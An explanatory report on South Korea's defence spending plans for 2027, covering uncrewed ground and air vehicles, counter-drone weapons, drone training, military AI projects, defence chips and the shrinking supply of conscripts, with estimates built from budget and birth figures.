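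Hanwha plans six basic types of ground vehicle by 2030, including one of about 30 tonnes. By 2029 it also wants to have the technology to operate its K9 howitzer, the Chunmoo rocket launcher and a new infantry vehicle with or without a crew, according to *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진…2030년 UGV 풀라인업 구축* (최, 2026). These are company goals, and the army has not committed to buying the results.

### Korean Air's LOWUS

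LOWUS is a stealthy, jet-powered drone meant to fly alongside crewed aircraft such as the KF-21. The pilot could send it ahead to look for air defences or draw fire, which would keep the more expensive aircraft and its crew further from danger. The drone has to keep formation and carry out orders by itself, because a fighter pilot is too busy to steer a second aircraft.

Korean Air unveiled LOWUS in February 2025 as a demonstrator to test the technology, so it is not yet a weapon the air force can order. By 2027 it is due to fly in formation with a KA-1, a propeller-driven aircraft that directs air strikes. The KA-1 is much slower than a KF-21, so a successful flight would be only an early step. The main accounts of the enacted budget do not mention LOWUS. It may receive money from a general research programme, but there is no public sign of funding to produce it.

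On Armed Forces Day in 2025, the military showed mock-ups of LOWUS and of a second stealth drone, which is meant to scout and strike targets on its own. BizHanKook reported that the second drone's development stopped after the previous government cut research funding, but work resumed under Lee. The outlet called the mock-ups a letdown at an event meant to show weapons ready for service.

A 2024 government survey cited by Samil PwC rated South Korea's uncrewed aircraft technology at 83 percent of the American level, eighth in the world. Uncrewed ground vehicles scored 82 percent and ranked fifth, while uncrewed vessels scored 77 percent and ranked ninth. These percentages are rough judgements, but the rankings are consistent with the state of the projects, since the ground vehicle has a production contract and LOWUS is still a demonstrator.

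### Crashes at the Pocheon demonstration

On 16 September 2026 the ministry held its first defence drone technology show, at a training range in Pocheon, north of Seoul, to test private companies' drones in military conditions. Several crashed, even though they had worked in rehearsal (박, 2026, *사전연습 땐 멀쩡했는데…첨단드론 잇따라 추락, 실전에선 버틸까*).

A medium-sized jet drone from Korea Aerospace Industries, which also builds the KF-21, crashed just after take-off. An attack drone designed to ram its target could not fly properly. A swarm of rotor drones and a missile launched from a drone also failed, according to Segye Ilbo's editorial *軍 드론 잇따라 추락, '첨단 전력'이라 말할 수 있나* (2026). The newspaper asked whether the military could call such equipment advanced.

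These were companies' products at a demonstration, and some may never have been candidates for purchase. Prototypes also often crash. Still, four different types failed on the same day, after successful rehearsals and with no enemy jamming. The swarm's failure is the most relevant to the budget, because parliament raised funding for swarm research less than three months later. The extra money is easier to defend as a way to fix an immature technology than as a step towards using it soon.

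### Shooting drones down

The two main ways to stop a drone are jamming, which drowns out its radio link or satellite navigation signal, and "hard-kill" weapons, which damage the drone itself. Jamming works well against a remote-controlled drone because the pilot can no longer steer it, but less well against a self-targeting drone, which may need no radio contact for its final approach. More autonomy in North Korean drones would therefore make hard-kill weapons more important to South Korea.

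The enacted budget includes 12.1 billion won ($8.9 million) to start developing technology to destroy drones with a high-power laser. The laser heats one spot on a drone until its body, motor or electronics fail. Each shot costs little more than the electricity, whereas a missile can cost far more than the drone it destroys. But the beam has to stay on the same spot long enough to do damage, it can only hit one drone at a time, and fog or rain weakens it. Development begins in 2027, so the technology will not protect bases that year.

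For now the military also relies on guns. On 23 June 2026 the Air Force Missile Defense Command held the country's first live-fire counter-drone drill, in which Vulcan rapid-fire guns shot at a swarm of low-flying drones. A Ukrainian defence publication questioned how realistic the drill was. Bahk (2026) reports in *Ukrainian outlet's critique exposes gaps in Korea's counter-drone strategy* that the air force defended the exercise, while experts called for more realistic training. Realism matters because a target on a predictable course is much easier to hit than a drone that a skilled pilot is steering towards the gun.

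Buyers have also lacked a common way to compare counter-drone systems. In June the government issued a national standard for testing them, intended mainly for sites such as airports and power stations (안, 2026, *공항·발전소 드론 위협 막는다… 韓, 대드론 성능시험 국가표준(KS) 제정*).

### The 500,000 "drone warriors"

The "500,000 drone warriors" scheme aims to teach every member of the armed forces to operate a drone. The enacted budget gives it 67.3 billion won ($49 million), or about 135,000 won ($99) per person. The budget ministry's September figure for drone training was 88.2 billion won. If both figures cover the same programme, parliament cut its funding by almost a quarter.

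South Korea plans to train 500,000 "drone warriors". A defence ministry official said that the number represented the size of the military, although Samil PwC put its actual strength at about 450,000 in July 2025. The ministry plans to have about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and 60,000 by 2029, or roughly one per squad. Some reports gave a higher target when the ministry announced the scheme in June. AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026) gave a target of 110,000 drones by 2029, which the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, then lowered to about 60,000, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

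The official said that service members should be able to operate drones "just as they use personal firearms", which could mean anything from taking off, looking over a hill and landing safely to flying an explosive charge into a moving vehicle. An attack like that takes far more practice, and a conscript who shares one drone with seven others will not get much. In 2026 there is one training drone for every 45 people. The scheme will probably produce many soldiers who understand drones and a smaller number who fly well enough to attack with them.

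The training would also have to continue indefinitely. About 300,000 of the military's 500,000 members are conscripts or other enlisted soldiers, and most of them serve for around 18 months. The military would have to train some 200,000 newcomers every year to keep the whole force qualified, though those who leave take the skill into the reserves.

The scheme is part of a wider change in who controls drones. A single drone operations command used to control most strike drones. The ministry is handing the command's combat units to the army, navy, air force and marines, and turning the command into a headquarters that develops ideas, supports purchases and works with companies. Officials said they were following Ukraine, which gradually moved drones from special units into ordinary brigades and battalions.

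The defence journalist 오 (2026) warned in *드론본부가 '옥상옥' 되는 순간, 드론전은 진다* that the new drone headquarters could become an extra layer of bureaucracy. By the ministry's own account, the reorganisation cost little more than a new sign and some office changes, paid for from the old command's budget. The ministry answers that its "mission is changing, not shrinking". Giving each service its own drones makes sense, since a ship and an infantry squad need different ones. But it also makes duplicate purchases more likely, so the headquarters will need enough authority to prevent them.

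### K-Blue UAS and Korean-made parts

The 2027 budget funds the start of K-Blue UAS (uncrewed aircraft system), a new certification scheme for South Korean drones. The name follows the American Blue UAS list, which shows military buyers which drones have passed security checks and contain no banned Chinese components. The Korean scheme probably has a similar purpose, but its rules are not in the budget reports.

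Some of the necessary tests already exist. In July the state's defence quality agency issued the first three standards for military drones, according to 뉴스토마토's *군사용 드론 표준규격서 3종 제정…비행성능 시험방법 등 포함* (2026). One defines terms and categories, and the other two explain how to test multi-rotor drones of up to 25 kilograms. The flight tests cover endurance, speed, hovering, automatic routes, emergency return and obstacle avoidance. The environmental tests include heat, cold, damp, dust, vibration and wind. These standards should make it harder to sell the military drones that work only in good weather, but they do not cover hidden software or the origin of parts.

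Ahn wants military drones to use only Korean parts in place of Chinese ones. He worries that China could stop deliveries in a crisis, or that a component could contain software that leaks a drone's position. South Korea makes good batteries and memory chips, and Hanwha says that at least 98 percent of the Arion-SMET is Korean, with parts from about 40 local suppliers. But the engine in LOWUS comes from Ukraine, and the September proposal had more money for foreign-made attack drones than for several Korean crewless projects combined.

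Price is the main difficulty. Chinese companies can make drones, robots and their key parts at substantially lower cost, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies. This matters a great deal for single-use drones, though hardly at all for large reconnaissance aircraft. If Korean parts doubled the price of a single-use drone, the same budget would buy half as many.

The government hopes that larger orders will bring drone prices down. In June it promised about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) of public demand for drones over five years (정, 2026, *앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다*). The arms-buying agency also wants to start combining different ministries' orders in 2027, so that companies make large numbers of a few models instead of small batches of many (최, 2026, *방사청, 드론·대드론 공공수요 통합획득 추진*). Common batteries would also help, and planned standards would bring small civilian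 and military drone batteries into line with the United States in size and performance (The Korea Herald, 2026, *S. Korea to set standards for small drone batteries to boost compatibility*).

Large orders of a few models are risky because drone designs in Ukraine can go out of date within months. The ministry wants a separate law that would let it buy drones sooner and improve them with feedback from the troops, rather than setting every requirement in advance. The International Institute for Strategic Studies notes that South Korea's existing fast-track routes mostly cover prototypes and trials, so a drone that succeeds in a trial can still have to go through the slow ordinary process.

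### How a squad would divide the work

Suppose a squad of eight has to find out whether enemy soldiers are in a farmhouse. Without machines, two people might scout ahead, two cover them with a machine gun and three get ready to search the building, while the leader directs them. A reconnaissance drone and an armed ground robot change the division of work:

| Task | People without machines | People with machines |
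|---|---|---|
| Leading the squad | 1 | 1 |
| Scouting ahead | 2 | 0 |
| Covering fire | 2 | 0 |
| Operating the drone | 0 | 1 |
| Operating the robot and its gun | 0 | 1 |
| Guarding the two operators | 0 | 1 |
| Searching the building | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

On the way there, the robot follows the squad and carries up to 450 kilograms of water, ammunition and batteries, or 56 kilograms for each of the squad's original eight members. The drone's camera covers the far side of the house. The robot stops behind a wall, and its software marks a figure at a window. The operator has to judge whether the figure is a soldier or a farmer, and the leader decides whether to fire. Three people still go inside, because neither machine can search a cellar or take a prisoner. The operators need a guard because they don't notice anyone approaching from behind while they watch their screens.

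The squad needs seven people instead of eight. It could perhaps manage with six if one operator handled both machines, but then nobody would be watching the drone's video while the operator aimed the gun. The larger benefit is safety, because nobody has to walk up to the house first.

The machines also create work elsewhere, because someone has to repair them, charge their batteries, protect the radio network and study the video. *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다* (송, 2026) makes this point about the ministry's aim to have about 30 times as many drones. The American Reaper has nobody on board, but it needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, maintenance staff and a satellite link. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps set up its first unit dedicated to maintaining large drones. If the squad's two machines create one full-time job behind the lines, the army needs as many people as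 before.

Few squads will have such a robot soon. The whole Arion-SMET contract comes to about 830,000 won ($610) per squad when spread over some 60,000 squads. Park Mae-hun, who leads Hanwha's research on combining crewed and crewless vehicles, said the military would have little reason to use the machines if it kept operating as before. He wants it to test new tactics in combat experiments.

Those experiments will need to include jamming. If the enemy cuts the radio link, the Arion-SMET drives back the way it came, taking the machine gun and supplies with it, and the drone may also be lost. That would leave seven soldiers to do the work of eight, so a cautious commander might keep the eighth soldier.

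## AI for support work, command and military chips

Machines that move supplies or watch the fence of a rear base are less exposed to jamming than robots in combat, and their mistakes usually do less harm. The enacted budget includes 28.5 billion won ($21 million) to try out such machines and 56.5 billion won ($42 million) to develop military chips. Most of the non-weapon AI that the defence ministry says is working is office software, such as a program that forecasts the ministry's pay bill. AI that helps commanders plan operations is still in development.

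### The D.AX trial

D.AX, the new physical AI trial, covers transport, base guarding and the handling of dangerous materials. The ministry chose these jobs because it expects machines to free many soldiers from them. Its budget announcement, as 이 reported it, does not specify the bases, the machines, the intended results or an end date.

The trial could include driverless lorries, patrol robots or robot arms that stack ammunition. All of these would be easier to run on a base than on a battlefield, because the army controls the roads, can put up its own radio masts and can keep people out of the way. For the same reasons, a successful trial would not prove much about how such machines would perform near the front.

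A good measure would be the number of people on duty before and after the robots arrive. Suppose a base has six gates and posts two guards at each for three eight-hour shifts, which takes 36 people a day. Replacing one guard at each gate with a robot frees 18. If one person per shift can supervise all six robots, the base needs 15 fewer people a day, minus whoever repairs the robots. If each robot needs its own operator, the number of people on duty doesn't fall.

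The national AI action plan of February 2026 gives a rough timetable. The ministry is supposed to have AI systems working alongside people in non-combat jobs by the end of 2029 and in combat by the end of 2030. D.AX therefore looks like an early test, with general use at least two years away.

### Twenty quick projects

The Defence AX Sprint, which adapts civilian AI products for military use, is further along. According to Kim's *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (2026), the ministry had chosen developers for 20 projects by August 2026 and will put 40 billion won ($29 million) into them by 2027. That averages 2 billion won ($1.5 million) each. Other ministries also run Sprints. The name refers to products that companies can bring to market within one or two years, unlike ordinary research, according to Asia Business Daily's *Automated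 Office Delivery and Pothole Detection... Ministry of Land Accelerates AI Commercialization* (2026).

The best-known project is a tactical smartphone from a group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company. Each type of drone now needs its own controller, but the phone would let a soldier fly drones from different makers. It would also interpret during joint operations with American troops. Its AI runs on the phone, so it should still work without a link to a data centre.

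Samsung has supplied the US Army with tactical phones since 2018, which is good evidence that the handset works and is secure. The drone control software is new, though, and will only work if drone makers let it connect to their aircraft. The South Korean military has also been wary of smartphones because of the security risk.

Other projects include:

- **3D maps:** software turns drone video into a three-dimensional map while the drone is still flying. It can do this by comparing the same point in pictures taken from different positions.
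- **Equipment lifecycles:** a model predicts how long equipment will last, which could let mechanics replace a part before it breaks.
- **Open-source intelligence:** software sorts and analyses public material, such as news reports and social media posts.

The rest of the list includes weather forecasts for operations, medical AI, video surveillance and simulations of counter-drone defence.

Each company first adapts its product, then military units test it, and the ministry extends it to the whole armed forces if it works. The last step is the least certain, because the Sprint's budget is far too small to pay for it. Giving one phone to each of the military's roughly 60,000 squads, at an assumed 1 million won ($740) each, would cost 60 billion won ($44 million), one and a half times the budget for all 20 projects.

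The enacted budget also provides 12.4 billion won ($9.1 million) for defence start-ups and 17 billion won ($13 million) for trials of small firms' technology with the military. The ministry more than doubled this support. The trials may matter more than the grants, since a start-up without a military customer has few other ways to show that its product works in the field.

### Software already in use

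The clearest results so far come from 국방전산정보원, the ministry's computing centre. Its model for forecasting military pay was 97.6 percent accurate in 2025, up from 88.1 percent in 2023. Unspent pay funds at year-end fell from 161.8 billion won ($119 million) in 2024 to 35.3 billion won ($26 million) in 2025, which the centre attributes to its forecasts by service and rank.

The difference of 126.5 billion won is more than four times the D.AX budget. Better forecasts let the ministry plan other uses for this money in time, but the difference is not a saving, because the ministry would not have spent it anyway. Changes in recruitment or pay may also explain part of the drop.

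The centre has also introduced voice and text chatbots that answer questions from the country's 2.6 million reservists at any hour. It cut the false alarm rate from 54 percent to 1 percent in a tool that detects computer faults. A finance chatbot was right 90 percent of the time in tests, and the centre is aiming for 95. That error rate is tolerable when a clerk can look up the rule, but it would be far too high in a tool that reports enemy movements to a commander.

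### Data, computers and closed networks

The finance chatbot runs a small open-source language model on the ministry's own graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculations. This suits the military because its internal network is closed to the outside, and staff on it cannot log in to a commercial chatbot. Someone has to bring each version of the model onto the network and install it on local computers.

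Isolation keeps out many hackers, but it does not help if someone brings in a model trained on data that an enemy has tampered with. Under the action plan, from the end of 2026 the ministry should hold regular "red team" exercises, in which friendly specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computers. Most military data is secret, and even arms makers have limited access to it, according to the action plan. Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, told military officials at a seminar in September that AI firms therefore rely on artificial data or foreign public data, which can make their products less accurate and less safe in the field (최, 2026, *왜 네이버가 국방에?*).

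Choi Byung-wook of the telephone company SK Telecom said at a seminar in August that the military also manages data separately for each system, so the records often do not connect or match (이, 2026, *국방 AI도 '풀스택'…"예산·소요제기 체계 바꿔야"*).

Before AI can count the working howitzers in range of a bridge, someone has to establish which database entries refer to the same gun. One database may list a howitzer by its model, another by its serial number and a third as a dot on a map. Engineers call the shared definitions and links used to do this an ontology. Satellite images and radio traffic need extra preparation because a language model cannot use them in raw form.

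Naver Cloud proposes to build military models in two stages. Its engineers would first partly train a model outside the military network, on public data and unclassified military data. They would then take the model and their tools inside the network and finish the training with secret data. The military would keep control of its secrets, but it would need engineers with security clearance, who would probably have to repeat the second stage whenever the company improved the base model.

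The ministry plans a secure cloud where arms makers and start-ups could design, train and test AI together, in compartments with different security levels. It also plans a catalogue of its data and dedicated AI data centres. The main accounts of the enacted budget give no separate amounts for any of these.

Sharing computers across projects would also help. An SK Telecom manager described a financial group that pooled its graphics processors instead of letting each subsidiary buy its own. The group cut total costs by about 12 percent and kept 70 to 80 percent of its processing capacity in use. SK Telecom has an interest in selling such systems, but the military seems to have the same problem, since each project tends to build its own computing system.

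People who understand both AI and the military are also scarce. Lieutenant Colonel Shin Sang-woo, who works for the presidential AI committee, said at the August seminar that the armed forces need enough expertise to lead AI projects from start to finish. Without it, they have to rely on a supplier's claims about what its product can do.

The action plan would let officers and sergeants take a master's degree in AI while serving, starting in mid-2027. It presents the degree partly as preparation for a civilian career, so some graduates will presumably leave soon afterwards. In June the ministry chose Hannam University to run a defence AI training centre with a budget of 26.8 billion won ($20 million) over five years, according to 박 (2026), in *한남대, 268억원 규모 '국방 AX 거점' 사업 선정*.

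### Will the military use Korean-made models?

Under the action plan, the ministry is supposed to develop a defence foundation model, a large general model that engineers can adapt to many tasks, by the end of 2027. It would be based on the Korean models that the government is funding. In July Jeon Jun-beom, the ministry's head of AI planning, said that the ministry would adapt proven civilian models because time and money were limited. *국방부 "민간 모델로 한국형 통합 플랫폼 구축"* (남, 2026) reports that these would include language models and "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change.

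The ministry calls its goal "sovereign AI", according to *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026). Security rules and worries about who controls the data already limit the use of foreign AI, which gives Korean companies an advantage. *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* (유, 2026) reports that Naver is pursuing command systems and SK Telecom a specialised language model. NC AI is also competing, according to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026). In July a consortium led by Hanwha Systems became the preferred bidder for a 24.2 billion won ($18 million) large-scale defence AI project, according to a ZDNet Korea headline.

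A foreign open-source model on an isolated computer cannot send secrets abroad, and its maker cannot switch it off, which weakens the security case for Korean models. The foreign model could still contain hidden flaws and might handle Korean military language badly. A Korean model also gives the military a local developer to call when the model fails.

The military could become dependent on one company even if it buys Korean AI. *국산 AI 써도 기업에 종속?* (김, 2026) describes an industry debate about how the military could change suppliers without replacing its existing systems. This question is more pressing because Naver Cloud prefers subscriptions to one-off contracts. A subscription would pay for regular improvements, but a supplier that the whole army relies on can raise its price. The ministry would be in a stronger position if its contracts let it keep the finished model and connect it to other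 companies' software.

### What AI could do for a staff officer

Staff officers gather information, prepare options and turn a commander's decision into orders. Suppose a brigade's staff has to find out whether the enemy is about to cross a river. With AI, the work might go like this:

1. Software collects drone video, intercepted radio messages, patrol reports and the weather forecast.
2. One model marks 12 vehicles in the video, while another picks out the places and times in the patrol reports.
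3. The system links records that seem to describe the same thing, so that 12 vehicles on video and "a dozen trucks" in a report do not become 24.
4. It writes a short summary, with links to the video and reports.
5. It suggests options, such as watching the bridge or blocking the road, and lists which units are close enough and have the supplies.
6. The officer checks the summary and corrects the options, the commander decides, and the staff send the orders.

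Most of the time saved comes from the first four steps, which can otherwise take hours of reading and phone calls. The third step is the riskiest. If the trucks in the report were a second group, the system has counted only half the enemy force, and the officer could not detect the error from a well-written summary. The officer therefore needs links to the original material and enough time to open them.

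South Korea is developing some parts of such a system, but the Defense Ministry has not announced a complete one in service. The ministry's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) lists "AI combat staff" for commanders and "AI policy staff" for the minister as long-term plans.

| System | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pay forecasts and reservist chatbots | In use |
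| Finance chatbot | Built, with accuracy still improving |
| Open-source intelligence, weather and interpreting tools | In development under the Sprint |
| Defence foundation model | Due by the end of 2027 |
| AI glasses for soldiers and junior commanders | Research |
| AI combat staff | Long-term plan |

Private companies are ahead of the ministry in some areas. The newsletter *DEFENSE TECH NEWS & ISSUE* (미래국방 국가기술전략센터, 2025) has an item on Kill Web Matching, an "AI staff" product for military decisions. A product being on sale does not mean that headquarters use it every day.

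Command technology has so far mainly served battalions and larger formations, and the glasses are an attempt to bring this kind of help to smaller units. The state electronics institute ETRI began developing them in 2026 and agreed in September to work with the Korea Military Academy, according to Financial News' *ETRI-Korea Military Academy to Develop AI-Based Future Defense Technologies* (2026). The glasses would show a soldier nearby hazards and combine what several soldiers see into one picture for their commander.

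Experts disagree about where to begin. Son Dae-kwon, a former head of the army's logistics command, wants the military to pick one part of a strike mission and connect it from sensors to the decision. Naver Cloud would start with logistics, education and administration, where data is available and results are measurable. Naver Cloud's approach seems better for a first attempt. If a model predicts that an engine will fail in March, mechanics will know by April whether it was right, whereas a peacetime army gets little feedback on its attack plans.

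### Chips for drones, robots and vehicles

The 56.5 billion won for defence semiconductors is for developing new technology rather than buying finished chips. The budget announcement does not specify the types, but the action plan calls for low-power chips that can run AI inside a machine. Such a chip can let a robot analyse its own video, so it can still recognise objects when the enemy jams its link to a data centre.

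Such a chip has to be efficient because it shares a battery with the motors. If a small drone needs 150 watts to fly, adding a chip that uses 30 watts cuts its flight time by a sixth. Heat is also a problem in a sealed case with no room for a fan.

Ordinary commercial chips may fail in extreme cold, heat or vibration. Their makers also tend to replace them with new models within a few years, while armies keep vehicles and missiles for decades. Imported chips bring the same supply and security risks as Chinese drone parts.

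These arguments are strongest for expensive, long-lived equipment and much weaker for a drone that will fly once. The tactical phone also suggests that good commercial electronics are enough for some military jobs, given the right software and security.

South Korea has succeeded in making memory chips, which store data, but AI also needs processors. The action plan puts the country's share of the world market for "system semiconductors", the group that includes processors, at about 3 percent. The government wants to raise that share to 10 percent by 2030.

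Neither the budget announcement nor the action plan gives a date for the first defence chips. Designing, making and testing a new chip usually takes several years, so the $42 million is unlikely to change any weapon in 2027. A single processor for the most advanced production lines can cost several hundred million dollars to design, so the money is more likely to pay for research or simpler chips.

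### The action plan and slow purchasing

The action plan's defence chapter contains seven tasks and uses almost the same phrase as Lee, promising a "smart, elite, strong force" in which soldiers and AI work together. Its main deadlines are:

| Deadline | What the defence ministry should have done |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Appoint a chief AI officer, propose a defence AI law, open AX hubs and design a single purchasing system for AI |
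| End of 2026 | Write cloud security rules and new contract rules for AI |
| Mid-2027 | Catalogue military data and start the AI master's degrees |
| End of 2027 | Develop the defence foundation model and open the cloud zone for companies |
| End of 2028 | Run an AI data centre jointly with civilian partners |
| End of 2030 | Open a military-only AI data centre and update AI in weapons at least every six months |

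Progress on the first group looks mixed. The ministry has an AI planning chief, and there is an AX hub in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, and the project at Hannam University. But the ministry was still promoting the defence AI law in September, so that part of the plan appears to be late.

Slow purchasing is the most common complaint. According to the action plan, the military takes 10 to 20 years to acquire a weapon, while AI changes every 6 to 12 months. The military has no separate system for buying software. In an interview with 이 (2026), *김득화 펀진 대표 "국방 무기 경쟁력, 획득 속도가 관건"*, Kim Deuk-hwa, who runs the defence AI company Funzin, called the purchasing rules the most urgent problem. He said military buyers need to feel they are allowed to try something new.

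Budget limits also cause problems. Choi described a project that needed at least 3 billion won ($2.2 million) for computing equipment alone, but the application had to keep the total cost under 1 billion won ($740,000). An applicant who stated the true cost would have to drop the project or split it up, and splitting it would create more of the disconnected systems Choi complained about. Son said officials were considering more flexible limits for AI projects.

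Many of these critics sell AI to the military, and at least four speakers at the August seminar worked for SK Telecom. But the government describes the same problems in its plan, so the complaints aren't just marketing. The ministry's response is to adapt civilian models and use the Sprint to test products quickly. The plan also calls for a single purchasing system for AI in both weapons and support systems.

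A new version can break something that worked in the old one, so updating a weapon's AI every six months means testing it again every six months. The plan would reduce this testing by certifying software in separate modules, and it requires a way to return to the previous version of the foundation model if the new one fails. Going back to the old version is probably enough for a chatbot, but a unit in combat may not discover the fault in time.

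The ministry's response on data is the catalogue and the cloud zone, with access only for South Korean organisations. Some experts want it to go further before it buys much AI. *국방 AI 풀스택 경쟁 시작됐다…한국형 해법은 '연결'* (한, 2026) reports the argument that connected data, a common operating system for AI and secure infrastructure should come first. *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제* (정, 2026) quotes Kwak Ki-ho, head of the state weapons laboratory's AI institute, who believes that future wars will depend on how quickly a military connects its data, not on who has better weapons.

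Kwak's claim goes too far, because an army with perfect information can still run out of shells. The advice to connect the data first is right for AI combat staff, which would be of little use without records from many systems. But an interpreting app or a 3D mapping tool needs almost none of those records, so the ministry has no good reason to delay either one until the catalogue is finished.

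## The shrinking supply of conscripts and the plan for personnel

South Korea's armed forces will probably shrink from about 450,000 people to 350,000 by 2040 even if the government changes nothing, because so few boys were born around 2020. The defence ministry accepts that total in its reform plan, which would halve the number of conscripts and add about 40,000 officers and sergeants. But the army says applications for junior officer and sergeant posts are already falling. The enacted budget raises pay for these posts and nearly doubles the number of standing reservists, former soldiers who serve part-time for pay.

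### What "shortage" means

Reports about the troop shortage mix up several numbers:

| Measure | Recent figure | Projection or target |
|---|---|---|
| Men turning 20 | 257,000 (2022) | 228,000 (2035), 120,000 (2043) |
| Men entering active service | 185,000 (2025) | – |
| Actual strength | about 450,000 (2026) | about 350,000 (2040) |
| Authorised strength | 500,000 (2018 reform plan) | Not yet public |

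*병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장* (송, 2026) gives the ministry's projections for the number of 20-year-old men. There were 332,000 as recently as 2019. Some of these men don't become conscripts because they fail the medical examination, do alternative service, or become officers or sergeants. The number entering active service fell from 256,000 in 2013 to 185,000 in 2025, according to *정신질환 앓아도 현역으로?* (박, 2026).

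Actual strength is the number of people in active service, including officers and sergeants. Authorised strength is the number of posts the military is supposed to fill, and a shortage in the strict sense is the gap between the two. If the 500,000 posts in the 2018 plan still apply, the military is about 50,000 people short.

Press reports differ on the current size of the force. 뉴스토마토's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) gives about 450,000 and a cut of about 100,000 by 2040. 김 (2026), in *“이등병 사라진다”…근본부터 확 바뀌는 한국 군대*, gives 480,000 and a cut of 130,000. Both end at about 350,000. The higher starting figure may count posts instead of people. A ministry official said in August that the size of the cuts would stay secret until the president approved the plan.

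### From births to the size of the force

Official projections don't include a figure for 2040, but it can be estimated from births. About 140,000 of the roughly 272,000 babies born in South Korea in 2020 were boys, who will turn 20 in 2040. In 2025, 185,000 men entered active service, equal to about 81 percent of the roughly 228,000 men who turned 20 that year. At the same rate, about 113,000 men would enter active service in 2040.

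Conscripts serve 18 months, so the military has about one and a half years' worth of them at any time. In 2040 that would be 170,000 conscripts. Adding the 180,000 officers and sergeants it has now would give a force of 350,000.

| Year | Men turning 20 | Entering service at 81% | Conscripts serving | Whole force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 228,000 | 185,000 | 278,000 | 458,000 |
| 2035 | 228,000 | 185,000 | 278,000 | 458,000 |
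| 2040 | 140,000 | 113,000 | 170,000 | 350,000 |
| 2043 | 120,000 | 97,000 | 146,000 | 326,000 |

This method is rough because many men enlist after 20 and terms in the navy and air force are slightly longer. Still, it gives 458,000 for 2025, close to the actual strength of about 450,000.

Nearly all of the remaining fall comes after 2035. The ministry is preparing for this drop, which officials call a second demographic cliff. The enacted budget, however, covers one of the better years for conscription. Around 255,000 men will turn 20 in 2027 because South Korea had a small baby boom in 2007, with almost 500,000 births.

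In his New Year message for 2026, Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, called the year the last "golden time" to respond to the fall in conscripts. A sergeant with ten years' service in 2036 has to join in 2026, so the best time to recruit future sergeants is before the number of conscripts drops sharply, even if that makes the ministry's language sound premature.

The projections to 2043 are more reliable than most forecasts because the men who will turn 20 by then have already been born. A higher birth rate now could not add any 20-year-olds before the late 2040s.

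### The force planned for 2040

Ahn presented the reform to President Lee on 5 August. The ministry has published the percentages and most of the totals. The numbers of conscripts, leaders and civilians below are calculated from those figures and a current active force of 450,000.

| | Now | 2040 target |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | 270,000 (60%) | 130,000 (37%) |
| Officers and sergeants | 180,000 (40%) | 220,000 (63%) |
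| Standing reservists | 3,700 | 50,000 |
| Civilian staff | about 106,000 | about 100,000 |
| All defence personnel | 560,000 | 500,000 |

The target for conscripts looks achievable. Keeping 130,000 in service takes about 86,000 recruits a year, and at today's rate 113,000 men would enter service in 2040 and 97,000 in 2043.

The target for officers and sergeants is much harder to meet. The military would need 23 percent more of them, while the number of men and women turning 20 would be nearly 40 percent lower than in 2025. Many of the extra sergeants would have to come from the about 27,000 men a year whom the military would no longer need as conscripts under the plan. 송 cautions that the ratio of 37 to 63 indicates the direction of the reform and does not yet fix the number of posts.

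The cuts would come in three steps, ending in 2030, 2035 and 2040. A ministry official said earlier reforms had caused difficulties by cutting troops too abruptly. The army would keep its basic structure of corps, divisions and brigades, but merge some corps and create new brigades for guard duty.

According to *현역병 ‘4→3계급’ 축소... 국방부, 64년 만의 군 인력 구조 대수술* (임, 2026), the ministry also wants to cut the number of conscript ranks from four to three, because 18 months of service leaves little time to climb through them. Sergeants would have five ranks instead of four, since some now spend up to 17 years in the second-highest rank. The extra promotion may persuade a few sergeants to stay, but it would not bring in new ones.

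The timetable has slipped. In June the ministry expected to finish the basic plan by July, and in August an official said it would be ready by autumn. On 5 October it still needed approval from the defence reform committee and then the president. By 18 November Kang Shin-chul had replaced Ahn as defence minister, inheriting Ahn's plan, according to 최 (2026), in *당정 “육사, 충청권 이전…국군사관학교 1+2+1 통합교육”*.

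### Too few sergeants and junior officers

The government can conscript men as privates, but most officers and sergeants volunteer. The military would therefore still be short of them even if the birth rate had never fallen. 이데일리's *육군, 부사관 대수술…“2028년 희망자 전원 장기복무 전환”* (2026) reports that the army sees a double crisis, with fewer young people and a smaller share of them applying for junior leadership posts.

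Conscripts' pay has made it harder to recruit sergeants. In 2025 a conscript in the top rank earned 1.5 million won ($1,100) a month, and the state could add up to 550,000 won ($400) to his savings. He could also leave after 18 months. A new sergeant has more responsibility and serves longer, so a small difference in pay is unlikely to attract many people who have other options.

The enacted budget tries to widen that difference:

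- Basic pay for lieutenants and the two lower ranks of sergeant rises by 5.9 percent, which brings a new staff sergeant to the 3 million won ($2,200) or so a month that Lee promised.
- The bonus for joining as a short-service sergeant rises from 10 million won to 12 million ($8,800).
- A new scheme matches sergeants' savings by up to 300,000 won ($220) a month for three years.

A sergeant who saves enough to get the full match would receive 10.8 million won ($7,900) in matching funds over three years. With the extra 2 million won of bonus, that comes to about 356,000 won ($260) a month, or 12 percent of starting pay. This may matter more to a young person than the 5.9 percent rise. But conscripts can still get a larger monthly match than sergeants if their scheme continues on its 2025 terms.

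Starting pay should reach about 40 million won ($29,000) a year by 2029, 11 percent above the 2027 level. The ministry has also promised to bring mid-career leaders' pay closer to that of comparable staff at medium-sized companies, and to build large blocks of military flats in cities. These promises are important because a joining bonus won't help retain a sergeant with eight years' experience whose family is tired of living near a remote base.

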